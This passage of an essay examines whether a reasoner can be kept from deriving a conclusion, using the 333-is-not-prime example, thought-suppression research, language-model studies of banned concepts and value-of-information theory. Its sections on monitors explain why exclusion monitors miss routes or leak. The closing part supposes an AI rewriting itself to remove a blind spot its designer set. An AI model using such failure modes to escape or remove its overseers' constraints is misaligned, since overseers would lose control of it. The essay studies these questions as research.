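The Miller–Rabin test shows the difference even for 333. The remainders 50 and 169 establish that it is not prime, but neither of them is a factor, and nothing in the calculation mentions 3 or 111. With 333 this hardly matters, since anyone can find the factors in a second. With larger numbers it can matter for a long time. In 1876 Édouard Lucas showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a number of 21 digits, is not prime, by a method that revealed no factor. Nobody knew the factors until 1903, when Frank Nelson Cole announced them:

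2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

For 27 years, mathematicians could be certain of the conclusion and have no idea how to write the number as a product.

The prediction argument explains why factors are so much easier to withhold. Suppose again that someone publishes the product of two secret primes, here with 512 binary digits each. A reasoner can predict with near certainty that a factoring program would report two large factors, so it would learn little by running the program just to confirm that they exist. But there are more than 10¹⁵¹ primes of that length. Unless the reasoner can narrow them down, its credence that any particular one is a factor stays practically zero as long as it doesn't factor the product.

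How much this helps depends on what the designer wanted to hide. If it is a yes-or-no answer, a reasoner who is confident of the right answer already has what the designer wanted to hide. A mathematician who is 98% sure that 333 is not prime will correctly say that there are 68 primes below 340, even without a proof. If it is a factor, a key or a working procedure, the reasoner can be almost certain that one exists and still be unable to use it. For example, someone who reads that two companies have found weaknesses in widely used cryptography may believe the report without knowing how to exploit those weaknesses.

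A reasoner can still use a belief to decide where to look. Few people would spend years searching for the factors of a number that might be prime. Cole knew from Lucas's work that his number had factors to find, and he reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding them.

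## Monitoring and thought suppression

A mathematician with orders not to work out whether 333 is prime has to notice when a calculation is about to settle the question. This is the starting point of an argument that deliberate avoidance defeats itself:

1. To avoid a conclusion reliably, a reasoner needs a monitor, meaning some part of it that recognizes steps toward the conclusion and stops them.
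2. A monitor can recognize those steps only if it represents the conclusion.
3. Representing the conclusion amounts to knowing it.

If all three premises are true, only a reasoner that already knows a conclusion can reliably avoid it.

Psychologists found a similar puzzle in people who try to suppress a thought. Wegner, Schneider and colleagues pointed out in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987) that a person who plans to suppress a thought must also suppress the plan, because the plan refers to the thought. This seems to require "a state of knowing and not knowing at once". Freud avoided the contradiction by proposing that an unconscious part of the mind could know a thought and keep it from the conscious part.

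### Avoiding a conclusion without knowing it

A reasoner that works only from a list of permitted topics doesn't need a monitor of this kind. A mathematician who studies only triangles and circles will probably never reach the fact about 333, and the list contains nothing about 333, primes or division. The designer of the list knew what to leave out, but the mathematician doesn't need to. However, this mathematician also can't add, and if the designer permits addition, the mathematician can derive casting out nines. So someone has to check in advance what can be derived from each permitted topic.

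A monitor can also work from cues much cruder than the conclusion. A smoke alarm responds to particles in the air and has no representation of a fire, which is why burnt toast sets it off. Similarly, a monitor could halt any calculation in which the digits 333 appear, without representing the claim that 333 isn't prime. But this monitor would stop the harmless sum 333 + 418, and would miss the same number in binary, 101001101. If the mathematician multiplied 3 by 111, it would react only after the product was on the page, too late to prevent the discovery.

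Even a monitor that represents the target precisely may represent it only as a question. Cole knew the question of which numbers divide 2⁶⁷ − 1 for years before he knew the answer. Similarly, a rule against trying any divisor on 333 doesn't reveal which divisors work, because it covers 7, which doesn't divide 333, as well as 3, which does. But representing only the question protects very little when the answer is easy, because a mathematician who has the question about 333 in mind can answer it in about a second.

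The monitor may even know the answer, as long as it doesn't pass it on. A court officer can cut every report of a trial out of the newspaper before the jurors read it, so that the officer knows what the reports contain and the jurors don't. If the officer and the jurors were parts of one mind, it would be hard to say whether that mind knew. The designer of an exclusion could accept either description, provided that the part answering questions never learned the target. (Whether an agent able to change itself would keep such a monitor is a separate problem.)

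Avoidance may still be possible, but the argument suggests a tradeoff. A monitor is better at telling dangerous steps from harmless ones when it represents more of the target, but it then also has more information that could leak.

### Why no general monitor is exact

An ideal monitor would stop every step that leads to the target and no others. Suppose the AI that must not know what is in the basement keeps learning new facts. Before the AI accepted each fact, the monitor would check whether that fact and everything the AI already believes together imply the target.

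In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm can perform this check correctly for all premises and all statements, even in first-order logic, the standard logic of "not", "and", "all" and "some". A program can go through all proofs in order of length, and if the target follows, it will eventually find a proof. If the target doesn't follow, the program may search forever, and there is no general way to tell that it should stop.

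A monitor that gives a result for every case must therefore sometimes be wrong, either by blocking harmless steps or by missing a route to the target. Avoiding all such errors means leaving some cases undecided, and the designer still has to choose whether the AI may go ahead in those cases.

The theorem doesn't apply to some narrower tasks, such as testing whether a number is prime. But this doesn't help with 333, because the rules of arithmetic already imply that it isn't prime. A monitor that checked whether the mathematician's knowledge implied this conclusion would flag every step, including 2 + 2 = 4. The designer instead needs to know how close the mathematician is to reaching the conclusion.

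A monitor could measure closeness by looking ahead a fixed number of steps. If the mathematician could draw any of 20 inferences at each point, there would be 160,000 chains of four inferences, which a computer can check easily, but about 10 trillion chains of ten. A short search would therefore miss longer routes to the target, and extending it soon takes too much computation. A monitor that finds the target has also derived it, so the designer would have to keep the monitor apart from the mathematician, like the court officer.

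### The white bear experiments

Humans are the only capable reasoners with a long record of trying not to think about particular things. In the first experiment by Wegner and colleagues, 34 students each sat alone and spoke their thoughts into a tape recorder in five-minute periods. After a practice period, half of them tried not to think of a white bear, ringing a bell whenever they said or thought of it, and then tried to think of one. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order. The averages below count a bell ring, a mention, or both together as one sign of the thought.

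| Group | While trying not to think of a white bear | While trying to think of one |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed the thought first | 6.3 | 22.1 |
| Suppressed the thought second | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Suppression reduced the thought, but both groups still thought of the bear more than once a minute. The thought usually came back when a student had finished a sentence and fallen silent. Students who began by suppressing the thought later showed more signs of it than those who began by thinking of it, a result called the rebound effect.

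The rebound appeared again in a second experiment, which added a group of students who were told to think of a red Volkswagen if a white bear came to mind. When they later tried to think of the bear, they averaged 21 signs of thinking about it. Students who had first suppressed the thought without a substitute averaged 34, and those who began by trying to think of the bear averaged 15. However, the substitute did not make the initial suppression more successful.

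Wegner and colleagues explained the difference by what people do when they are told only what not to think about. Nobody can concentrate on "not a white bear", so their attention wanders over the room. They might try the light switch, find it dull and wonder what they were supposed to be doing, which brings back the bear. The light switch and everything else they tried also become linked with the bear and can later remind them of it. People given a single substitute thought form fewer of these links.

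Wegner later developed this into ironic process theory, in which suppression combines a conscious, effortful search for distractions with an unconscious monitor that checks for the unwanted thought so that the person can notice it and turn away. The monitor takes hardly any effort, so stress, time pressure or another task weakens only the search for distractions. The monitor then keeps the person sensitive to the thought while they are less able to distract themselves from it. The monitor has to represent the thought it checks for, which is a premise of the self-defeat argument.

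In *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing* (2009), Wegner describes a word-association task in which people who had to answer quickly blurted out a word more often when trying to suppress it than when trying to concentrate on it. In another experiment, speakers described a triangle to a listener who could see it but could not see a second, larger triangle. Speakers said "small triangle" more often when they were told to conceal the larger one, which gave away that it existed. This failure is especially awkward for an exclusion because a correct answer to a related question reveals the secret.

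Still, Wegner wrote that successful control is probably far more common than ironic effects. He noted that these effects are often small, and that experimenters often have to add a distraction or time pressure to produce them.

### How strong the effects are

Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001) found a small to moderate rebound in a meta-analysis of controlled studies on thought suppression. Its size depended on the thought and on how researchers measured the rebound.

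In *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) analyzed 83 effects from 31 studies, mostly comparisons between people who suppressed a thought and people who concentrated on it. They separated studies that gave people an extra mental load, such as a string of digits to remember, from those that didn't. They expressed each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive d means that people who suppressed the thought had it more often or more readily.

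| When researchers measured the thought | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| During suppression, without load | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 |
| During suppression, with load | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 |
| After suppression | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.35 |

The large negative effect shows only that people who try to avoid a thought have it less often than people who try to have it, which is unsurprising. The result under load is more surprising, because the people trying to avoid the thought had it more often. If reasoners in general worked this way, an exclusion that depended on effort would be weakest when the nearby questions were hardest.

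The rebound is the least certain of the three results. Small studies are more likely to be published if their results are striking, and when Wang and colleagues corrected for this, the rebound was no longer statistically significant. They caution that the correction may be imprecise when results vary as much as these do. They found no sign that load changes the rebound, but only three of the effects they analyzed were rebounds after suppression under load.

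Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, concludes that nobody has convincingly demonstrated the paradoxical effects in healthy people. In the meta-analyses, between 18% and 46% of the individual results on rebound went in the opposite direction. The measure is also doubtful because it depends on people noticing and reporting their own thoughts. It is unclear, for example, whether a fleeting memory of the instruction counts as thinking about a white bear. Where a rebound does occur, something other than a monitor may cause it. People may notice the thought returning and infer that they want to think about it, or they may resent the ban.

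### Blocking a memory

Suppression appears more effective in another type of experiment, called think/no-think. Participants learn several dozen pairs of words. The experimenter then repeatedly shows them the first word of most pairs and tells them either to recall the second word or to keep it out of mind. In a surprise test at the end, participants remember the words they tried to keep out of mind less well than words from pairs that did not reappear after the learning phase. According to Niczyporuk, researchers have replicated this many times, and it happens even when participants earn money for each word they recall.

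To test whether people have merely lost the link between the two words, researchers use a new cue, such as "insect" and the first letter of "roach". People usually still do worse on blocked words, though this result is less robust. Brain scans suggest that blocking happens when activity in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in control, reduces activity in the hippocampus, which is involved in retrieving memories.

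Trying to block a word also makes people worse at remembering unrelated material shown just before or after the attempt. Psychologists call this an amnesic shadow. It resembles the damage to nearby facts when researchers make a language model forget something.

Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, tried the method on people's own worries. In an online study, 120 adults from 16 countries listed events that they feared, hoped for or felt neutral about, with a cue word and a key detail for each. Over three days, 61 practiced blocking their fears and the other 59 practiced blocking neutral events. They practiced blocking each event 36 times, seeing its cue for four seconds each time.

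Afterwards, participants recalled the details of blocked events less often than those of events they hadn't practiced on, and imagined them less vividly. Only one person in 120 remembered more details of the blocked events than before the training. Six of the 61 people who blocked fears found them more vivid afterwards, but five of the 61 reported the same about fears they hadn't blocked. After three months, the extra forgetting was no longer detectable, but there was no rebound. Participants were also less anxious and depressed after the training, and the improvement in depression lasted at least three months.

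This is good evidence against the idea that suppression is bound to backfire. But Mamat and Anderson trained people to first recognize the feared event and then stop thinking about it, and people can cut a thought short only if they know what it is.

Substitute thoughts can avoid some of this. The Association for Psychological Science's *Controlling Our Thoughts Is Harder Than It Seems* describes a 2019 experiment by Kwok and colleagues, in which ten people spent seven seconds either imagining something colored, such as a red apple, or trying not to. They then saw a red image with one eye and a green image with the other, and reported which color looked stronger. They tended to report the color of the object they had been avoiding, even if they believed they had kept it out of mind. When they thought of a white cloud instead, the bias disappeared. The sample was small, but the result fits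 the idea that trying not to think of something leaves a trace of it, and that thinking of something else avoids this.

### Telling a language model what to avoid

Telling a language model not to mention something puts that thing's name in the prompt, and the model has to process the name to obey. Several groups have looked for a white bear effect in models given such instructions.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Each prompt introduced a topic, banned a word and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The researchers measured the probability that the model would produce the banned word next. The word was generally more probable soon after the ban than after the longest stretches of text. Text related to the topic produced the largest effect, and repetition produced the smallest. GPT-OSS-20B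 showed little or no effect, or the reverse.

Mann and colleagues call this ironic rebound, but the comparison is a weak test of it. A language model often becomes more likely to use a word it has just read, whether or not the word is banned, and a comparison with much later text can't separate this effect from the effect of the ban. Their more informative experiment switched off the models' attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on, one at a time. About 27% of the heads made the banned word more likely and 30% made it less likely. Typically, 15 to 20 heads produced at least 80% of the rebound.

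Ramnauth and Scassellati made the missing comparison in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (May 2026). They began with prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment." They left some unchanged, and to others they added an instruction to include a white bear, an instruction not to mention one, or a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers. Another version banned any allusion to a large white arctic mammal, without using the words "white bear". They then used probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a concept is present.

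Llama-3.1-8B never used the forbidden terms after a ban, but it used them in 10% of its answers when the prompt didn't mention the concept. The probe could still easily detect the banned concept inside the model. At the last token, its average score was 0.67 after a ban and 0.39 when the prompt didn't mention the concept, in the layer where these scores differed most. The difference shrank in later layers, but the concept stayed easy to detect there when the model was told to include it.

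Ramnauth and Scassellati didn't consistently find a full white bear effect, in which a concept is easier to detect after a ban than after an instruction to include it. Overall, concepts the model was told to include scored highest, and banned ones scored lower but far above absent ones. The banned concepts also slightly influenced what the models wrote. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often turned to crisis management and safety planning. The researchers caution that a probe shows only that information is recoverable, not that the model uses it to obey the ban.

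Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether instructions can change what a model represents, not only what it writes. He asked Claude models to write a certain sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how strongly the word was present in the model's activity as it wrote. The word was weaker when the model was told not to think about it, but still stronger than other unrelated words. Promising a reward or threatening a penalty for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction. In the newest models he tested, Opus 4 and 4.1, even a word they were told to think about faded to the normal level by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on what they wrote.

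A model may be able to obey such an instruction without inspecting its own thoughts. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads carry earlier words forward fairly indiscriminately, and that the instruction changes how strongly they do so. If so, a model can reduce its representation of a word without a monitor that searches for it, which contradicts the first premise of the self-defeat argument.

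Researchers disagree about whether models can monitor themselves at all. In other tests by Lindsey, models sometimes detected concepts he had inserted into their internal activity. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) ran a similar test on open models and added trials in which only the prompt was odd, for instance a prompt describing the model as obsessed with some subject. Llama-3.1-70B often reported internal tampering there too. When given a choice of internal tampering, an odd prompt or neither, it did hardly better than chance. It may have detected something unusual without being able to locate it.

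This criticism doesn't affect the aquarium result, because Lindsey measured the models' activity instead of asking them about it. But Singh and colleagues give designers a reason not to rely on a model to report when its reasoning is approaching a forbidden conclusion.

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) is about suppressing conclusions rather than single words. A model is given the answer to a question and must write reasoning that leads to it. Models told not to reveal the answer remained anchored to it, even when they avoided copying it. The paper's explanation is that a model under such a ban has to keep the answer represented to check each word against it. Giving the model a plan for structuring its reasoning worked better than the ban, much as thinking about a red Volkswagen did for Wegner's students.

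### From unwanted thoughts to undrawn inferences

In nearly all these experiments, the person or model already has the thought it is supposed to avoid. Someone told not to think of a white bear fails by thinking of it once. A mathematician avoiding an inference has not yet drawn it, and could think of 333 a hundred times without failing, as long as they never divided it by 3. A rebound would still be a problem, because each time the number came to mind, they would have another opportunity to divide it.

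The success of the think/no-think experiments doesn't transfer well to derivable knowledge either. Someone who has forgotten the second word of a pair can't reconstruct it from the first, because the first doesn't imply it. A mathematician who forgot that 333 is not prime could work it out again in a second.

Some older research comes closer to undrawn inferences, and its results are discouraging for a designer. Wegner and colleagues mention studies from around 1940 in which people heard or read a series of words and tried not to respond with color names. They knew in advance what kind of thought to avoid, but not which one. They often came up with colors anyway, even when threatened with an electric shock. In 1983 Gordon Logan found that people can stop an action halfway, but that a thought seems to run to its conclusion as long as whatever prompted it is still present. For an expert who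 recognizes multiples of 3 at a glance, seeing the number may be enough to complete the inference.

One practical lesson probably carries over, since it has been observed in both people and language models. A designer would do better to give the mathematician another subject to think about than to forbid them to think about 333, because a ban, unlike a substitute, has to name or describe what it forbids. But a substitute only occupies the mathematician's attention, and they can't use it to answer a student who asks how many primes there are below 340.

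## Deliberate ignorance: reasons to refuse knowledge

Deliberate ignorance is a conscious choice not to seek or use available knowledge. A mathematician who could reliably avoid working out whether 333 is prime would still need a reason to avoid it. Deliberate ignorance looks hard to justify when the knowledge takes no effort or money to get, because people can use it to choose better, or ignore it if it is useless.

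The statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem to this effect in 1967. Torsell (2024) points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Hosiasson had published a forerunner of the argument in 1931, and that Frank Ramsey had written a similar one in an unpublished note.

### Why free information pays on average

*The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives an example in which you are deciding whether to go out, and you think sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to you in any weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so you should stay in.

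Now suppose you can first find out for free whether it is raining. If it isn't, going out is worth 10, the average of 14 and 6.

| | Raining (credence 1/3) | Not raining (credence 2/3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Go out | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Find out, then choose | 8 | 10 | 9⅓ |

Finding out is worth 1⅓ to you, because it lets you pick the better option in each column instead of one option for both.

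The general proof, which Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out before criticizing it, makes the same comparison. Write EU(A | E) for the expected utility of act A given answer E, meaning the average value of its outcomes, weighted by how likely they are if E is true. Then

choosing now is worth max over A of Σ cr(E) × EU(A | E)

learning first is worth Σ cr(E) × max over A of EU(A | E)

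The first line is the maximum of averages and the second is the average of maxima, so the second is never smaller than the first. It is larger whenever you give some credence to an answer that would make another option better than your original choice.

The theorem concerns averages, so true information can still do harm in a particular case. If it is windy, you learn that it isn't raining, so you go out and get 6, when you would have got 8 by staying in.

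### Working something out as a way of gathering information

Good was thinking of outside evidence, but Pettigrew uses Hacking's more lenient version of probability theory to extend the theorem to inferences. In this version, the possibilities include inconsistent ways of labeling sentences true or false, as with impossible worlds. Each step of reasoning rules some of them out, much as evidence does.

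In Pettigrew's example, a logic student named Jonas has to say whether a formula is true in all four rows of its truth table. There are 16 ways to fill in the column of results, and only one has "true" in every row. If Jonas considers them equally likely, he starts with a credence of 1/16 that the formula is always true. Each row he completes rules out half of the remaining columns, so his credence rises to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and finally 1.

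A mathematician whose credence that 333 is prime is one third can reason about 333 in the same way. Suppose they can buy a ticket for 20 cents that pays a dollar if 333 is prime. Buying it without checking has an expected profit of about 13 cents. If they do the division first, they will buy the ticket only if 333 turns out to be prime, for an expected profit of one third of 80 cents, or about 27 cents. The division takes about a second and, by their own estimate, adds about 13 cents to their expected profit.

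Hacking used this idea to explain why being unsure of "it's raining or it's not" seems irrational, even in a theory that permits uncertainty about logic. Checking it takes almost no effort and the result is often useful, so a sensible person would have checked. The same reasoning counts against refusing to work out whether 333 is prime once a related question depends on the answer.

Even so, thinking always takes some time or attention. In Pettigrew's version of an example from Friedman, a person counting windows overhears a remark from which she could work out which way Park Avenue runs. She shouldn't work it out, because she would lose count. If she instead overhears a stranger describing numbness in the face and blurred vision, she should stop counting and think about what those symptoms mean. Pettigrew's rule for both cases is to compare the expected benefits and drawbacks of each activity.

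### When refusing is reasonable

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The information costs nothing, and having it doesn't make any option better or worse.
- The agent will learn which one of several answers is true, where the answers don't overlap, and will update on it correctly.
- The agent will want the same things afterwards and will choose rationally.
- Other people's behavior doesn't depend on whether the agent knows.
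- The agent has precise credences and maximizes expected utility.
- The knowledge has no effects except through the agent's own choice.

Schwarz gives a simple counterexample to the first. You would rather read a crime novel than a biography, but someone offers to tell you who the villain is. If you accept, the novel loses its suspense and you will settle for the biography. Knowing the villain's name would spoil the novel, whatever the name was.

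An odd way of reporting the truth can also make information harmful. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If you ask, its owner will answer "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. You can take a gamble that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it isn't. The gamble has an expected loss of a third, so you would decline it. But if you take either answer at face value, your credence in teal rises to one half and the gamble seems to offer an expected gain of a half. You would then accept a gamble that you now consider bad, whichever answer you hear, so it's better not to ask. This exception doesn't help anyone who wants to avoid the fact about 333, because a sound calculation gives whichever of "prime" and "not prime" is true.

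#### Knowledge that tempts a later self

Someone who expects to use knowledge badly has a reason not to acquire it. When Julius Caesar found letters that Romans had written to his defeated rival Pompey, he burned them. Seneca, who tells the story, thought Caesar did it to avoid becoming angry.

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, model a consumer whose preferences change over time. The consumer doesn't know how much a good will affect their future welfare, but could find out for free. If they can't commit in advance, they may stop learning before they know the answer.

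For example, a woman thinks on Monday about a drink that a friend will offer her on Friday. The drink would give her pleasure worth 4 and do later harm of either 6 or 12, which she considers equally likely. Either way, she would rather not drink it. But she knows that on Friday she will give the later harm only half its proper weight.

If she remains ignorant, she will compare 4 with 4.5, half the average harm, and decline. If she learns that the harm is 12, she will compare 4 with 6 and also decline. If she learns that it is 6, she will compare 4 with 3 and accept, a loss of 2 by Monday's standards. Finding out therefore leaves her worse off by 1 on average and can't benefit her.

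According to a review by Brocas (2000), people with such preferences may even make an irreversible investment on which they expect to lose money, just to commit themselves to not acquiring information later.

#### Knowledge that others can exploit

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that a threat works only on someone who receives it. Similarly, a robber can't make a shop assistant open a safe if the assistant doesn't know the combination, and may not try if a sign on the door says so.

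Ignorance deters other people only if they know about it, which is why a sign announcing it matters. Not knowing something also gives less protection when one could easily work it out. A robber who wanted to know whether 333 is prime would tell the mathematician to do the division. Refusing to derive a conclusion therefore protects someone only if the derivation takes longer than the robber can wait.

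Predictions can have a similar effect to threats. In one of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist has put a dollar in whichever of two boxes she expects you to take if you have nothing to go on. You expect her to be right, so choosing blindly should earn you a dollar. Someone then hands you a note that names the box with the dollar and is 90% likely to be correct. If you read it, you will follow it, and you can expect only 90 cents. (This calculation assumes causal decision theory, on which agents judge options by what they would cause.)

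*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applies a related idea to reasoning. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver sees it in time. An agent that decides everything by expected consequences will give way to any commitment it has learned about, so it does better to commit before it learns, or works out, what others have committed to. The race depends on how far each agent has got in its thinking, not on clock time. No real agent is logically omniscient, so each has to decide how long to think about the others before committing.

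This gives an agent a reason not to draw a conclusion it could draw, but Kokotajlo presents it as a danger because both drivers may throw out their wheels. He imagines two AIs that each resolve, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying slightly differently. Years later they meet and end up at war. An agent that thinks less before committing is also more likely to choose a bad commitment.

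One reply, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, suggested in April 2025 that an agent could resist this pressure by not simulating the other agent until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposal could stop a small conflict between commitments from escalating.

#### Aversion to risk

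Some people dislike risk more than expected utility theory permits. Lara Buchak's theory accommodates them by valuing an option at its worst outcome plus each possible improvement, weighted by less than its probability. For example, an improvement with probability p might get a weight of p².

Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, use this weighting for someone who holds one of 100 lottery tickets and doesn't know which. She can choose between two prize schemes:

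| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

The risky scheme pays at least $1,000 with probability 0.99 and a further $1,000 with probability 0.10. Its value to her is 0.99² × $1,000 + 0.10² × $1,000 = $990.10, so she prefers the safe scheme.

If she learned that her ticket was between 1 and 11, the risky scheme would be worth (10/11)² × $2,000, or about $1,653, and she would switch to it. If she learned that it was higher than 11, both schemes would pay the same. Learning the range would therefore amount to taking the risky scheme, which she now considers worse, so she would rather not know.

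She wouldn't have this problem if she could decide on the safe scheme now and stick to it whatever she learned. Campbell-Moore and Salow mention that such resolute choosers don't need to avoid evidence. Buchak, in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), traces the problem to the risk that evidence will be misleading. For a cautious person, the chance of being guided well doesn't always outweigh that risk. Buchak also left room for the view that avoiding evidence is a mistake when the aim is to have accurate beliefs, even when it is sensible in practice. Campbell-Moore and Salow disagree, arguing that if her kind of caution is rational, it applies to accuracy as well, so a cautious inquirer may sometimes do well to avoid evidence.

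People with imprecise credences may also have reason to refuse free evidence. Bradley and Steele (2015) show that Good's theorem doesn't hold for them under the plausible existing decision theories, and favor theories that permit but don't require them to refuse it.

#### Knowledge that may leak

The most straightforward reason to refuse knowledge is that it might get out. Suppose that knowing a fact would improve an agent's decisions by 0.5, but that there is a 1% chance of the fact leaking and doing harm worth 100. The expected value of knowing is

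0.5 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.5

Not knowing is worth 0, so the agent should refuse the information. Strictly speaking, this doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes that information carries no penalty, because the risk is a penalty. But the risk doesn't come from the act of looking, and the agent can't avoid it by ignoring what it has learned.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. The agent should look if the chance of a leak were below 0.5%, or if the fact would help with several decisions. For example, three nearby questions worth 0.5 each would bring the benefit to 1.5, more than the expected harm of 1. Refusal is therefore easiest to justify for a fact that is dangerous and has few other uses, which doesn't describe most facts of arithmetic.

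Refusing to derive an answer also achieves less when the reasoner can already guess it, because the guess can leak too. A reasoner is more likely to guess the answer to a yes-or-no question than a password or a working method.

### Kinds of deliberate ignorance

Hertwig and Engel (2016), in *Homo Ignorans*, drew psychologists' attention to such choices. They define deliberate ignorance as a conscious choice, by an individual or a group, not to seek or not to use information or knowledge. They list six functions it can serve:

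- It can regulate emotions and prevent regret, as when someone declines a genetic test.
- It can preserve suspense or surprise, as with the crime novel.
- It can improve performance, for instance by sparing a beginner discouraging comparisons.
- It can give a strategic advantage, including the ability to deny responsibility.
- It can make judgments fairer, as when musicians audition behind a screen.
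- It can keep the amount of information manageable.

Their definition covers both people who never learn something and people who know it and set it aside. A judge who disregards inadmissible evidence is deliberately ignorant in this sense but still knows what the evidence was, so only part of the definition fits an exclusion. Kornhauser notes that "ignorance" can mean the absence of a belief, an unjustified belief or the disregard of a fact, and that "deliberate" can describe a decision not to know one fact or a decision to find out about another instead. The window counter is deliberately ignorant in the last sense, because she never decides not to know which way Park Avenue runs.

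### What people choose not to know

Huntington's disease is an incurable brain disorder that usually begins in middle age. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a genetic test can show with near certainty whether they have. Most people at risk don't take the test before symptoms appear, and in the United States fewer than one in ten do. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) found that untested people were optimistic about their health and made plans, such as when to retire, as though they did not have the disease, rather than planning for both outcomes at even odds.

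Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017), in *Cassandra's Regret*, asked more than 2,000 adults in Germany and Spain whether they would want to know about various future events. Between 85% and 90% would not want to know about negative events, such as when their partner would die or whether their marriage would end in divorce, and 40% to 70% would not want to know about positive ones. Only 1% wanted to know everything they were asked about. The questions were mostly hypothetical, though, since nobody can tell a person when their partner will die.

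In a 2007 experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, one player chose between two real-money payouts for themselves and a stranger. Option A paid the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, while option B paid each of them $5. When choosers could see all the payments, 14 of 19 picked the fair option, B.

In another version, choosers still saw that A paid them $6 and B paid them $5, but not what the stranger would get. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the original ones or the reverse, in which case A was better for both players. Choosers could find out for free by clicking a button, but 14 of the 32 didn't. When the payments were the original ones, only 6 of 16 choosers picked the fair option. Dana and colleagues used the term "moral wiggle room" for the freedom that uncertainty gives people to act selfishly.

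These groups were small, but later research supports the result. *Ignorance by Choice*, a meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), combined 22 articles with 6,531 participants. About 40% of people avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect someone else, and having the option to avoid it reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points. People who chose to look were about 7 points more generous than people who got the information automatically, which suggests that generous people are more likely to look.

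Grossman and van der Weele propose in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* that people avoid looking because choosing selfishly with full knowledge would damage their opinion of themselves. In two experiments, many participants looked at the other person's payments only after making an ethical decision, and some paid to stay ignorant, so laziness or a lack of curiosity can't explain all of the avoidance.

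People also use ignorance as an excuse when they are the ones likely to be harmed. In *Strategic Self-Ignorance*, 58% of participants ignored free information about the calories in a restaurant-style meal, and those at risk consumed significantly more calories as a result. The habit appears to develop in childhood. In *Becoming an Ostrich*, Santhanagopalan, Risen and Kinzler (2025) studied children aged 5 to 10 and found that the older ones were more likely to avoid information that might be unpleasant.

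Few of these people are good models for a reasoner with a principled reason to stay ignorant. *You Oughta Know* argues that it is usually immoral to deliberately avoid knowledge that would move one to act morally. In the dollar game, for instance, ignorance protects the chooser's self-image at the stranger's expense.

### Conclusions people could have worked out

In nearly all this research, people refuse information that they could get only from the outside world. Someone who doesn't click the button can't work out the stranger's payments by thinking about them, so their credence stays at one half. Someone at risk of Huntington's disease can't deduce their test result either. A single refusal is therefore enough to keep these people ignorant, whereas the mathematician has to keep refusing to work out whether 333 is prime.

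A few experiments come closer to avoided inference. In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test themselves for an enzyme deficiency by putting saliva on a strip of paper. The deficiency was invented and the paper couldn't change color. Students who had heard that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy accepted the result fairly quickly. Those who had heard that it meant they were deficient waited longer and were more likely to repeat the test. People can therefore settle for less evidence when they like what it shows so far. But both groups reached a conclusion, and they could stop at a convenient moment only if they had some idea where the evidence was leading.

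In *Motivated Errors*, Exley and Kessler (2024) studied mistakes in reasoning about information people already had in front of them. People made certain simple errors more often when an error gave them an excuse to keep money for themselves than when they had nothing to gain from it. They were evidently able to reason correctly but sometimes didn't. Of all these findings, this is the closest to the case of a capable mathematician who leaves one easy step untaken. However, the tendency varied between people and between choices, and an average error rate doesn't show whether any individual failed to see the right answer or saw it and acted as if they hadn't.

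## Reflective stability: whether an agent keeps its blind spot

A mathematician with a good reason not to work out whether 333 is prime may change their mind next year. Similarly, an AI that can rewrite its own code or help design its replacement could remove whatever keeps it ignorant, so the blind spot lasts only if the AI keeps choosing to have it.

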